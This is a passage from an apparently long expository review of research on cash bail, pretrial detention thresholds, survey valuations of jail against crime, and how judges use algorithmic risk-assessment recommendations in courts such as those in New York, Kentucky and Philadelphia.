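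Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of a cash bail order on all defendants who received one, whether or not they paid. In about 200,000 Philadelphia cases from 2010 to 2015, an order raised the chance of conviction by 6 points from a base of 50 per cent, with a margin of error from under 1 point to nearly 12. It also increased the share of people held by about 17 points. If each of those detentions raised the chance of conviction by 14 points, as Dobbie, Goldin and Yang estimated, cash bail would raise convictions by only 2 or 3 points overall. The margin of error includes that smaller effect, but cash bail may also hurt people who pay. The amount of bail made no detectable difference.

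Gupta and colleagues estimate that cash bail also raised the chance of a new criminal charge by 0.7 percentage points a year, but the result is statistically significant only when they include cases from Pittsburgh. Defendants there are not randomly assigned to magistrates, because each magistrate covers a district. The researchers' test confirmed that strict and lenient magistrates in Pittsburgh saw different kinds of defendants. The estimate for Philadelphia alone is the same size but is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

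The researchers found no sign that cash bail brings people back to court, but their data could hardly have shown one. Court files recorded a warrant in about 1 per cent of their Philadelphia cases, while earlier researchers had found that 10 to 13 per cent of the city's defendants miss court, so the files probably left out most missed appearances.

### Does money at stake bring people back?

A better test came in February 2018, when Philadelphia's new district attorney, Larry Krasner, told his staff to stop asking for cash bail for 25 kinds of offence. The list included most misdemeanours and some felonies, such as burglary of an empty building. Magistrates could still set cash bail. Ouss and Stevenson analysed 22,589 cases from the six months before the change and the five months after. They compared the trend for the 25 offences with the trend for offences the policy did not cover, to remove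 the effect of anything that influenced both, such as the season.

Release on a promise to return to court, with no other conditions, rose by 11 percentage points, from about half of eligible defendants. Detention did not change. Most of the people who benefited would have been released anyway, by paying a deposit of $500 or less, agreeing to supervision, or signing for a debt they would owe only if they missed court. The policy changed the conditions of release but not who was released, which disappointed reformers but makes it useful for studying the effect of those conditions.

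Missed court dates and new charges did not rise. Ouss and Stevenson could rule out an increase in missed dates of more than about 0.9 points. (The paper gives "0.009 percentage point", evidently the same figure written as a fraction.) But only about 4 of the 11 points came from cash bail, and about 4 more came from supervision. Ouss and Stevenson therefore looked separately at offences for which cash bail fell sharply and supervision didn't change. For those offences, they could rule out that dropping cash bail raised missed dates or new charges by more than 1 or 2 points.

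Magistrates had been asking for bail money that made no difference. Ouss and Stevenson suggest they did so because a magistrate who releases someone on little or no bail may end up in the news if that person commits a terrible crime, while nobody ever learns that a bail order was unnecessary.

The finding concerns small sums in less serious cases. Even after the change, magistrates set cash bail for 30 per cent of eligible defendants, and they may have been right that those people needed it. Older research on larger sums found the opposite. Myers found in 1981 that higher bail in New York was associated with fewer missed court dates, and Helland and Tabarrok reported in 2004 that felony defendants released through a bail bondsman missed fewer dates than similar defendants released on a promise. Both studies match people by their records, so they share the weakness of the Harris County study.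 But a bondsman has his own money at risk and will look for a client who disappears. Bondsmen are less common in Philadelphia than elsewhere, so results from there may not hold where bondsmen handle most bail.

Some people miss court because they forget, confuse the date or can't get off work, and threatening to take their money does little about that. Ouss and Stevenson cite trials by Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, published in 2020, in which a citation form with a more prominent court date cut missed dates by 13 per cent, and text message reminders cut them by 21 per cent. If 30 people in 100 would otherwise miss court, a 21 per cent cut means about six fewer. Detention prevents about 16 missed dates for every 100 borderline defendants locked up. The trials involved people who had received a citation, so reminders may work less well for people facing serious charges, who have more reason to run.

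### Places that limited or ended cash bail

Maryland kept cash bail but changed its purpose. In October 2016, the chief judge of the state's District Court sent a letter advising judges and bail commissioners to use money only to secure appearance in court, to avoid setting amounts that people couldn't afford, and to deny release openly if a defendant was dangerous. A binding rule followed in July 2017. *What Is Bail For?*, by Jelveh and Becker, uses 179,117 cases from 2016 to 2018 to compare the 90 days before the letter with the 90 days after it, and with the 90 days after the rule took effect. It also checks the results against Virginia, which made no such change.

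By the later period, cash bail orders had fallen by 26 points, from 48 per cent of cases. Release without money had risen by 20 points, and orders to detain without bail by 6. The average bail amount, where it was still set, had dropped from about $40,000 to $11,000. Yet the share of people still in jail after three days fell only from 23.5 to 20.2 per cent. Many of those now released without paying would have paid quickly under the old system. For some of the others, commissioners and judges replaced cash bail with detention orders, especially for people accused of violent felonies, for whom detention without bail rose by 31 points.

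The change may have meant longer stays for such defendants. Jelveh and Becker estimated what the new system would have done with people who had got cash bail under the old one. About half would have been released after an average of two days in jail instead of 23. Roughly a fifth would have been held without bail, for 63 days instead of 43. Some of that fifth could have got out under the old system by paying bail.

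Missed court dates rose by 0.8 points and rearrests within a year by 0.1 points, but neither change was detectable. The margins of error are wide, and the data would also fit a rise in rearrests of up to nearly 5 points. The only statistically significant increase was among the third of defendants with the highest predicted risk of violence, whose rate of missed court dates rose by 4.3 points from 10.5 per cent before the reform. This could be due to chance. The table it comes from has 36 estimates of missed dates and rearrests for different groups, and two are statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce if the reform had no effect on any group. The other is a large fall in missed dates among white women.

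Albright (2022), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without a judge's decision. Most of them would otherwise have had to meet some financial condition. The programme cut detention by over 25 person-years a year, with no detectable effect on rearrest before trial. Krasner's policy left magistrates free to carry on as before, which may be why it didn't reduce detention.

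Other states went further than Maryland. Jelveh and Becker summarise the evaluations:

- **New Jersey** restricted cash bail in 2017 and based release decisions on a risk tool. Release without conditions rose by 9.2 points and detention after a hearing fell by 14.6, with modest effects on missed court dates.
- **New York** ended cash bail for many misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies. Reoffending fell among the people affected, most of all among those at low risk, but it rose in a high-risk subgroup. In a 2025 follow-up, Ropac found that the fall in New York City had lasted for fifty months, and that the reform had no effect in the rest of the state.
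- **Illinois** abolished cash bail altogether, and judges may now detain people only for dangerousness or wilful flight. Across 22 counties, the share of defendants detained fell from about 33 to 9 per cent. Many more people ended up under court supervision, which offset much of the drop in the jail population.

New York's results are the most useful for thinking about risk tools, because they suggest that the same reform can reduce crime among some defendants and increase it among others, which a statewide average would hide. The results also fit the judge studies. Detaining low-risk defendants prevents few crimes but can still make them lose their jobs, so it probably causes more crime than it prevents. For defendants who are likely to offend within weeks, the reverse may be true.

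California's experience was closer to Maryland's. After a 2021 court ruling that judges must consider ability to pay, detention fell in San Francisco but not across the state, because judges elsewhere began making the formal findings that allowed them to keep people in jail.

### The people every judge would hold

In the invented court with two judges, 500 of each 1,000 defendants would go home whichever judge they saw, and 300 would be held by both. The method measures the effect of detention only on the remaining 200, whose release depends on the judge. In Philadelphia and Miami, this borderline group was only about 13 per cent of defendants, and they were much more likely than others to face misdemeanour or nonviolent charges.

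The $55,000 figure can't be used to argue for releasing everyone held before trial. Defendants whom every judge would detain may be more dangerous than those judges disagree about, so detaining them may prevent more crime. They may also lose less by being detained, if most of them would go to prison after trial anyway. Dobbie and Yang say their estimates could be too high or too low for a reform as broad as abolishing cash bail.

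Who counts as borderline also depends on the court. Where every judge is strict, they disagree about people accused of trivial things, and detaining those people achieves little, while judges in a lenient court disagree about more serious cases. Daniel, with his battery charge and his violence flag, might be a borderline case in Philadelphia and a routine release in Dane County. An average for borderline defendants mixes high scores with low ones, but a judge deciding a particular case needs to know what detention does to people with that defendant's score.

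Evaluations of reforms like those in Illinois and New York are the best available evidence about defendants who are not borderline cases, because the reforms affect them too. These evaluations are weaker in one respect: a reform changes a whole state at once, and crime, policing and the courts' workload may change at the same time, as they did during the pandemic. The two warnings in this evidence, from New York's high-risk subgroup and Maryland's riskiest third, both concern the people a risk tool is meant to identify.

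## How much risk justifies detention

Suppose a county could prevent one robbery by jailing ten people for three months each. Nobody knows which of the ten would have committed it, and no court has convicted any of them of the offence they are charged with. Stevenson and Mayson ask whether this would be worth it in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022). A risk tool can at best estimate that each person has a 10 per cent chance of committing a robbery. A judge also has to know how bad three months in jail is compared with a robbery.

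### What the Supreme Court allowed

Until the 1960s, the official purpose of bail in the United States was to bring people back to court. Judges who thought somebody dangerous often set bail too high to pay. Between 1968 and 1984, 34 states passed laws that let judges openly restrict or detain people because they were dangerous (Mayson, *Dangerous Defendants*, 2018). Congress did the same for all federal courts in the Bail Reform Act of 1984.

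Under that Act, a court detained Anthony Salerno, an alleged Mafia boss, and his co-defendant Vincent Cafaro. They argued that the government may not jail people for what they might do, and an appeals court agreed. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that detaining dangerous people before trial is not punishment, as long as nobody intends it as punishment and it is not excessive for protecting the public. The government's interest in safety can then outweigh a person's interest in liberty. The justices stressed that the Act covered only people arrested for very serious offences, and they called detention before trial a "carefully limited exception".

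Stevenson and Mayson knew of no statute or court decision that says what probability of crime, over what period, justifies detention. Sometimes the designers of a risk assessment tool end up choosing that threshold. Mayson noted that New Jersey's law let judges detain someone based on the tool's recommendation alone, so whoever set the cut-off for the recommendation also set the threshold for jail. In the federal courts, detention is no longer the exception. Before the Bail Reform Act of 1984, they held about 24 per cent of defendants until trial, and in 2010 they held at least 64 per cent.

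Stevenson and Mayson draw two premises from the law. One is that detention must prevent more harm than it causes. This is an interpretation of *Salerno*, since a court could weigh safety against liberty without adding up harms. But a court would struggle to defend detention as proportionate if it did more harm than good.

The other premise is that the detained person's suffering counts in full. A court sentencing a burglar may give his suffering less weight because he deserves some of it, but before trial nobody has established that the defendant deserves any. If a judge gives a day in jail less weight because the defendant is probably guilty, the judge is treating part of that day as punishment, which the law forbids before trial.

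### The threshold

Whether to detain someone then depends on three quantities. Let *d* be the amount by which detention lowers the chance that the person commits a crime, *C* the harm of that crime, and *J* the harm of the detention. On average, detention prevents harm of *d* × *C* and causes harm of *J*, so it is worthwhile only if

*d* × *C* > *J*, or equivalently *d* > *J* / *C*.

In the robbery example, *d* is 0.1 for each of the ten people. Jailing them makes sense only if a robbery is more than ten times as bad as three months in jail.

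A risk score can differ from *d*, the net reduction in crime from detention. If supervision would lower someone's risk from 10 to 6 per cent, only the remaining 6 points count towards *d*, minus any later crime that detention causes. For the borderline defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, detention had no net effect on new crime, so *d* was about zero and crime prevention could not justify any amount of jail. For cash bail, *d* is the average effect of the order on everyone who receives it, and the harm of jail falls only on those who do not pay.

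The formula counts jail as a harm to all ten people, including the one who would have committed the robbery. Kaplan proposed a different formula for criminal trials in 1967, and Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, applies it to preventive detention. Kaplan counts only mistakes. Suppose someone has a probability *p* of committing a crime that jail would prevent. Detaining them is a mistake with probability 1 − *p* and then costs *J*, while releasing them is a mistake with probability *p* and then costs *C*. Detention is the better choice if *p* × *C* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *J*, which means

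*p* > *J* / (*J* + *C*).

If a jail stay is as bad as the crime it would prevent, Kaplan's threshold for detention is a 50 per cent risk and Stevenson and Mayson's is 100 per cent. Stevenson and Mayson object that a court may ignore the harm of a correct decision when it convicts a guilty person, who in theory deserves that harm. But someone held to prevent a crime has not committed it, so the harm still counts even if the prediction is right.

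### Asking people to choose between jail and crime

To compare *J* with *C*, Stevenson and Mayson ran an online survey, which Stevenson described on a UVA Law podcast, *Common Law S4 Ep 7*. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between, for example, a month in jail and being burgled. If they chose jail, the survey offered a longer stay, such as a year. At the end, they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. They answered similar questions about robbery and serious assault.

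The table shows the median answers and what they imply for a month's detention. The last two columns apply the two formulas, assuming that jail prevents the crime and that every day in jail is equally bad.

| Crime | Equally bad time in jail | Crimes a month in jail must prevent | Risk needed, counting harm to everyone detained | Risk needed, counting only mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day | 30 | even certainty is not enough | 97% |
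| Robbery | 3 days | 10 | even certainty is not enough | 91% |
| Serious assault | 1 month | 1 | 100% | 50% |

By these answers, jailing ten people for three months to prevent one robbery does as much harm as 300 robberies. That figure would be lower if the first few days in jail do most of the damage, for instance because people lose their jobs. The assault figure for a month in jail does not depend on this, because the median answer was itself a month.

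The people flagged by risk tools fall far below these thresholds. In a Florida study of COMPAS that Stevenson and Mayson cite, police rearrested 2.5 per cent of the highest-risk group for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent offence. Mayson reports that in Kentucky, 8.6 per cent of people with the PSA's violence flag faced a new violent charge within six months. Jailing one of them for six months would be as bad as six serious assaults, about 70 times the harm it could be expected to prevent.

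The real risk is higher than these rates because some crimes go unsolved. But to justify a month in jail by the survey's standard, the Florida group would have to commit 40 serious assaults for every violent rearrest. Some of those rearrests were probably for less serious violence, which would put the group even further below the standard.

The survey left out murder, rape and domestic violence. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* explains that almost everyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered, so the question makes little sense. This is a large omission, because even a small risk of a terrible crime can justify detention. If a murder is as bad as 40 years in jail, a month's detention is worthwhile if it has at least a one-in-480 chance of preventing one. For the Florida group to reach that level, about one in twelve of its violent rearrests would have to be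 for murder, which seems unlikely. But a judge may have better evidence in a particular case. If a man has threatened to kill his ex-wife and has just bought a gun, the risk could easily exceed one in 480, whatever his score. Stevenson and Mayson accept that the facts of a case can reveal enough danger to justify detention.

### Putting the harms in dollars

Economists usually compare such harms by estimating each in dollars. NORC's *Personal costs of crime are lasting and unequal* puts the average harm to a victim at $49,491 for an aggravated assault and $58,606 for a robbery. These figures include medical and mental health care, lost work and the risk of death.

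At these prices, jailing someone with a 2.5 per cent monthly risk of aggravated assault prevents harm worth about $1,240 a month. Detention is worthwhile only if a day in jail costs less than $41, including the loss of liberty. Local governments spend $25 billion a year on jails, or roughly $100 a day for each of the 700,000 or so people inside. Releasing one person would save less than that, since the jail would still need most of its staff.

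The threshold depends heavily on the price of a day in jail:

| Total cost of a day in jail | Risk of aggravated assault needed for a month's detention |
|---|---|
| $100 | 6% |
| $500 | 30% |
| $1,000 | 61% |
| $1,650 | 100% |

The last row corresponds to the survey, in which respondents judged a month in jail to be as bad as a serious assault. But they also judged three days in jail to be as bad as a robbery, and at NORC's estimate of the cost of a robbery, a day in jail would cost about $19,500. The survey answers imply that an assault is about ten times as bad as a robbery, while NORC estimates that a robbery is slightly worse. One reason may be that NORC's averages include the tenth of victims whose losses are at least ten times the median, while survey respondents may have pictured an ordinary mugging.

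Stevenson and Mayson avoided dollars because a rich person will pay more than a poor person to escape the same harm. Estimates based on lost work similarly count an injury to a high earner as worse. But pricing the harms in dollars does not justify current practice either. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang put the net cost of a typical borderline detention at $55,143 or more. At NORC's prices, that detention would have to prevent at least one more aggravated assault than it already does to break even, even with liberty valued at zero.

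### Can people judge jail in a survey?

People answering questions online may picture jail as worse than it is, so Stevenson and Mayson looked separately at respondents with relevant experience. Their article *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* (The Appeal, 2021) reports that nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had spent time behind bars, and another third reported experience of crime. The median answers in these groups were almost the same as in the whole sample. This is only partly reassuring, because someone whose brother had spent a night in jail would count as experienced.

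Respondents may also have underestimated how bad jail is. Few people know that detention makes a conviction more likely, and the survey did not test whether respondents took that into account. Small mistakes in their estimates would not change the result. Even if jail is only a tenth as bad as the median respondent thought, a month's detention would still require a 10 per cent risk of serious assault, four times the Florida group's risk of any violent rearrest.

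A median doesn't show how much respondents disagree, and the answers may depend on who is asked. Bambauer and Roth (2021) used a similar survey to study whether prison sentences are out of proportion to the crimes. According to Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, which the two pairs of researchers wrote together, Bambauer and Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison. Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference between the sexes.

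Jellema thinks surveys can't find a consensus because none exists. In a 2011 study he cites, Scurich and John asked former mental patients and psychiatrists about restraints in hospitals. The median patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, while the median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. By Kaplan's formula, the patients would require a 99 per cent risk before using restraints, and the psychiatrists 12.5 per cent. But patients know what it is like to be tied down, and psychiatrists may worry more about being hit. Stevenson and Mayson asked each person to imagine both harms, which should reduce this kind of bias.

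Jellema instead proposes choosing plausible values, seeing what threshold they give, and revising them if the threshold looks unreasonable. For an invented law that confines repeat violent offenders for up to two years, his first values give a threshold of 10 per cent. He rejects this as far too low, changes the values and arrives at about 50 per cent. Critics can see from this method which assumptions to dispute. But if someone can revise the values until the threshold looks right, it is mostly determined by their view of what it should be.

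### Whose harm counts, and how much

The survey covers only harm to the victim and to the person in jail. A robbery can also frighten the neighbors, and jailing a parent can harm children. Stevenson and Mayson expect that these indirect harms would not change their main result, but they did not measure them.

Another complaint is that much of the time defendants spend in jail before trial is not extra. American courts subtract it from any later sentence, so a defendant who would have served the month anyway may lose little by serving it early. Ferzan replies in *The Trouble with Time Served* that this credit does nothing for people whose cases end in acquittal or dismissal, and that it lets the state avoid the full cost of detention. The credit also weakens the case for detention. If the month in jail merely comes earlier, so does most of the crime prevention, and the total amount of crime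 prevented may hardly change.

The hardest objection is to the premise that the two people's suffering counts equally. A man who has threatened his neighbour is responsible for the danger she faces, so refusing to favour her can seem unjust. Stevenson and Mayson concede this, but they think favouring her is very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. The objection is strongest when there is good evidence of a specific threat. It is much weaker for someone with a high score, because most people with that score would not commit the predicted crime, and they cannot avoid detention by choosing to behave well.

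To justify a month in jail for the Florida group, a judge would have to count a detained person's suffering at about a fortieth of a victim's. People may be willing to make a similar discount when someone else faces confinement. In *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, Knighton, Murrie and colleagues questioned 153 jurors who had just decided whether to confine sex offenders as likely to reoffend. Of these jurors, 82 per cent thought that a 15 per cent chance of reoffending was enough to make someone "likely" to do so. They were judging sexual offences, which the jail survey left out, so the figures are not directly comparable. But Stevenson and Mayson worded their questions in the first person to avoid this kind of discounting, because they expected people asked about a month in jail for "George" to assume that he had done something bad.

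### Do rights rule out the calculation?

Many people think that the state may never jail a responsible adult for a crime he has not committed, however good the prediction. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued in 1970 that the government should not jail someone on an accusation unless it needs to hold him in order to prosecute him. On this view, a court could hold a defendant because he is about to flee or threaten a witness, but not because he might rob a stranger.

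Defenders of preventive detention point out that governments already confine people for safety, through quarantine, immigration detention and the commitment of people with dangerous mental illnesses. That governments do this does not show that it is right. Also, unlike a quarantined person, who cannot choose to stop being infectious, a defendant can choose not to commit a robbery.

The rights objection does not support current detention rates. Stevenson and Mayson treat the cost-benefit test as a minimum that *Salerno* requires, without endorsing it as the best policy. If people also have a right not to be jailed on a prediction, some detentions that pass the test would still be wrong, and those that fail would be no easier to defend.

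### Equally dangerous people who are free

Mayson also asks why the state may jail defendants if it may not jail other people who pose the same risk. She imagines a state that runs a risk tool on people renewing their driving licences at the Department of Motor Vehicles. The tool uses criminal records to find those with at least a 16 per cent chance of arrest in the next six months, and the state jails them for a short time. Most people would object, yet 16 per cent is also the risk for defendants in the top group of one Florida pretrial tool.

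An arrest does not by itself justify jailing a defendant for a level of risk that we would not jail other people for. A tool like the PSA already uses the current charge and any pending one to estimate risk. If Daniel's battery charge means he is more dangerous, his score should reflect that, and counting the charge again as a separate reason to jail him needs another argument. Suppose Daniel's friend has the same record and threw the same punches outside the bar, but left before the police came. He is just as dangerous as Daniel, and nobody proposes to jail him for it.

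Mayson concludes that the state has no more authority to restrain a defendant than to restrain an equally dangerous person who has not been accused of a crime. She calls this the parity principle and presents it as a challenge for others to answer rather than a proof. Someone might reply that Daniel's detention would end with his case, while his friend's would have no natural end. Mayson considers practical differences of this kind and finds that they at best partly justify treating defendants differently.

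The principle allows preventive detention, since a high enough risk might justify jailing anybody. Mayson suggests, based on existing law, that the threshold for detaining people who are not defendants must be at least a substantial risk of serious violent crime within six months. She thinks the same minimum should apply to defendants, and that risk tools should therefore measure and report the chance of a violent rearrest separately. A high score for the risk of any new arrest would not be enough to jail someone, even if most people with that score were rearrested.

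## Algorithms, judges, and judges with algorithms

Any threshold for detention requires an estimate of each person's risk. A court can leave that estimate to the judge. It can let an algorithm decide, as Kentucky's automatic release programme came close to doing for low-level offences. It can also show the judge an algorithm's advice and let the judge decide, which is how courts use the PSA.

People often use evidence about one of these policies to argue for another. Even if an algorithm predicts better than judges, judges who see its scores won't necessarily decide better, because they may ignore the scores or overrule them in the wrong cases. According to *Man and machine*, algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Early simulations had predicted much larger effects.

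### The algorithm alone in New York City

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) made an influential early case for algorithms in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They used the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose cases reached a release decision. New York law requires judges to consider only the risk of missing court, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates from the charge, the criminal record and the person's age. It did not use race. The algorithm was a long series of small decision trees, each sorting cases by a few yes-or-no questions and correcting errors left by earlier trees. The researchers treated every decision as either release or jail, so someone who got cash bail and couldn't pay counted as jailed.

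The judges released 73.6 per cent of defendants. They released over 90 per cent of those the algorithm ranked as low risk, but also almost half of those it ranked as the riskiest 1 per cent. Of the people they released from that riskiest group, 56 per cent missed court.

This doesn't prove the judges made mistakes. They may have known the risk and still thought it didn't justify jail. To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges, as the detention studies did.

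In the invented court, the lenient judge jails 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of the 700 released miss court. The strict judge jails 500 of 1,000, and 85 of the 500 released miss court. Suppose the court had kept the lenient judge's decisions but also jailed the 200 people the algorithm ranked as riskiest among the 700. The lenient judge released all 200, so the records show which of them missed court, and the selective labels problem disappears. If 70 of them did, jailing them would have cut the lenient judge's total from 140 to 70. That is 15 fewer than the strict judge's 85, with the same number of people in jail. Jailing 200 of the 700 at random would have left 100.

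In New York, the researchers divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient, and had 9.9 per cent fewer missed court dates. Jailing the same number in order of predicted risk would have cut missed dates by 20.1 per cent, and jailing only 2.8 points more in that order would have achieved the 9.9 per cent cut. If the judges had jailed by predicted risk, all the extra people in jail would have come from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants. Only a third did, because the stricter judges jailed people from all over the ranking, including many with a low predicted risk.

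This comparison would make the algorithm look better than it is if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risky people from things the records leave out, such as behavior in court. The people they released would then be safer than their records suggest. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on people released by the most lenient judges, then using it to predict how often the stricter judges' released defendants missed court. The predictions were about right, but they would have been too low if the lenient judges had this skill.

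### Replacing the judge altogether

The comparison with lenient judges applies only to a court that jails more people. Replacing judges with the algorithm would also release some people the judges had jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues filled the gaps with the outcomes of released defendants who had similar records. They estimated that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by 42 per cent without more missed dates. They call the outcome "crime" for convenience, but in the New York figures it means missing court.

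Filling the gaps this way makes jailed people look too safe if judges had good reasons for jailing them that the data leave out. So Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated the gains under the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would have missed court if released. The algorithm still achieved 58 per cent of the original estimated fall in missed court dates, or 44 per cent of the original estimated fall in jailing. Much of the gain remains because most of it comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released, and the records show what those people did.

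Other algorithms may depend more on how their designers handle the unknown outcomes of jailed people. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, trained models on Pennsylvania court cases using five methods. One assumed that everybody in jail would have come to court, and another that nobody would have. The others dropped the jailed people, gave extra weight to the released people who most resembled them, or assigned them the outcomes of the most similar released people. The choice of method sometimes changed the predictions more than switching to a different type of model did. No data could show which method was right. The models predicted poorly with every method, so a stronger model might be less sensitive to the choice.

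### Aims the algorithm ignores

An algorithm that predicts missed court dates can prevent more of them than judges do and still make worse decisions if judges also have other goals. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. For example, a New York judge may worry more that a released defendant will commit a robbery than miss a hearing, whatever the law says.

The simulation is reassuring on this point because defendants who are more likely to miss court are also more likely to be rearrested. With the same number of people in jail, an algorithm trained only on missed court dates would also have reduced rearrests by 11 per cent and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13 per cent. An algorithm trained to predict those serious crimes could have cut them by 57 per cent, and would still have led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions did.

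Judges may also want to avoid jailing a disproportionate number of Black and Hispanic people. Of the people judges jailed, 88.9 per cent were racial or ethnic minorities. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to jail, the share would have been 90.1 per cent, with slightly more Black people and slightly fewer Hispanic people. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a ranking designed to reduce the disparity could reduce both the disparity and missed court dates. A city that instead used the algorithm to reduce its jail population would have jailed far fewer people of every race.

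The simulation ranks people by risk alone, although a month in jail does more harm to a single parent with a job than to someone who would soon be serving a sentence anyway. It also ignores crime after the case ends, which detention increased among borderline defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. These omissions matter less if a city uses the algorithm to jail fewer people.

### Where the judges went wrong

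Judges did worse than the algorithm despite having more information. To investigate why, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another algorithm to imitate the judges by predicting from the recorded facts whether a judge would release someone. Following these predictions would have produced much better results than the judges' actual decisions. Whatever made judges depart from their usual patterns, such as mood or a defendant's clothes, seems to have led to more errors than insights.

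*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in over 22,000 bail hearings before 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The researchers set aside the decisions that no good decision tree could explain. For most magistrates, a tree at most five questions deep reproduced at least 85 per cent of the rest. Hearing records for a sample of the unexplained cases showed data errors, charges in other counties, and details that the magistrate had mentioned but the data lacked. So magistrates mostly follow rules, but each follows different ones. On matched cases, a magistrate agreed with his or her own earlier decisions 76 per cent of the time, while two magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time.

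The magistrates refused to release defendants without money in 82.5 per cent of cases. Two magistrates deciding at random at that rate would agree 71 per cent of the time, more than the 55 per cent observed. Either some magistrates are far stricter than others, or the matched cases were unusual. A single rule applied to everybody would at least remove the differences between magistrates, even if it had other faults.

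Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that judges would follow the algorithm every time. They acknowledged this and warned that only a trial in real courts could show the actual effect. The New York judges in the data already had recommendations from a six-item checklist, so the algorithm's advantage was over judges who had some advice but often did not follow it.

### What happened in Kentucky

Kentucky judges usually decide on bail during a short phone call with a court officer, who describes the defendant and the incident. For some years before 2011, the officer also gave the judge a risk level of low, moderate or high, based on a points checklist. In June 2011 a new state law told judges to release people at low or moderate risk without cash bail, unless they had a reason not to. The law made no recommendation about people at high risk.

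Stevenson analysed over a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). After the law took effect, judges set cash bail much less often, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Missed court dates and new crime also rose. Over time, judges returned to their old habits and the changes faded. Like Krasner's policy in Philadelphia, the law changed the conditions of release more than who was released.

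The law also makes it possible to separate the effect of a risk tool's recommendation from that of its prediction, which usually come together. Judges heard the same risk levels before and after June 2011, so they learned nothing new about any defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who now had a recommendation in their favour, with the change for high-risk defendants, who did not. The recommendation increased lenient bail decisions for marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent. An earlier presentation of the study put the increase at 50 per cent.

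If judges used the tool only for information, the recommendation should have had no effect. Albright's explanation is that it made a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to the recommendation when somebody released without cash bail commits a crime. Ouss and Stevenson suggested a similar motive for Philadelphia's needless bail orders.

Judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. They may have been reacting to facts that the score leaves out, or to race itself.

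### The price of going against the advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, put this idea into a formal model that starts from Kaplan's threshold. Let *a* be the cost of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and *b* the cost of releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court. Without any advice, the judge should release people whose risk is at most

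*a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose *b* is four times *a*, so that the threshold is 1/5, or 20 per cent.

Now an algorithm recommends jail. If the judge releases the person anyway and things go badly, the judge suffers an extra cost *e*, because a newspaper or a colleague will ask why the judge ignored the warning. The threshold for release becomes

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *e*).

If *e* is as large as *b*, the threshold falls to 1/9, or 11 per cent. Suppose the judge has heard from the defendant's employer and, given both this and the algorithm's warning, puts the risk at 15 per cent. The judge would release him if not for the fear of blame, but instead jails him, so the employer's information does not change the decision.

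Advice to release raises the threshold for detention. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, needlessly jailing someone is worse for the judge if the advice was to release. In Albright's, the advice reduces the blame for a release that goes wrong. If it halves *b* in the example, the threshold rises from 20 to 33 per cent, and the judge releases someone whose risk is 25 per cent. Albright's version seems more plausible for bail, since nobody can prove that a jailed person would have behaved well.

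McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that judges will follow advice too closely, and they suggest two changes to the tools. A tool should recommend jail less often than its predictions alone would justify, to offset the extra weight judges give its recommendations. It should also give no advice when it is least certain, so that judges can use their own information without fear of contradicting the tool.

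Their argument assumes that the judge starts out weighing the harms of detention and release correctly. If fear of bad press already makes a judge too strict, a lenient recommendation can reduce that fear and improve the decision. Under Kentucky's law, judges received recommendations only for release, so the advice could make them more lenient but gave them no new excuse to jail high-risk defendants.

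### When judges overrule the advice

Judges can also follow advice too little. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic region where judges had long received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges responded to the recommendation, since the release rate fell sharply at the score where the advice changed from release to detain. But they often overruled it, both to release and to detain.

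The researchers asked whether these overrides made decisions better. A judge who releases more people than the tool recommends will usually see more missed court dates and rearrests, but this may only mean that the judge cares more about liberty. So they compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70 per cent of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 70 per cent who had the lowest risk scores.

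Some of that 70 per cent had been in jail, so their outcomes were missing. To estimate them, the researchers again used the differences between judges. Suppose that, among people with low scores, a judge who releases 80 per cent sees 10 per cent of them miss court or get rearrested, and a judge who releases 90 per cent sees 11 per cent. Extending the trend suggests that a judge who released everyone with a low score would see 12 per cent. The last step is a guess about people whom no judge released, but the results were similar when the researchers fitted the trend in different ways.

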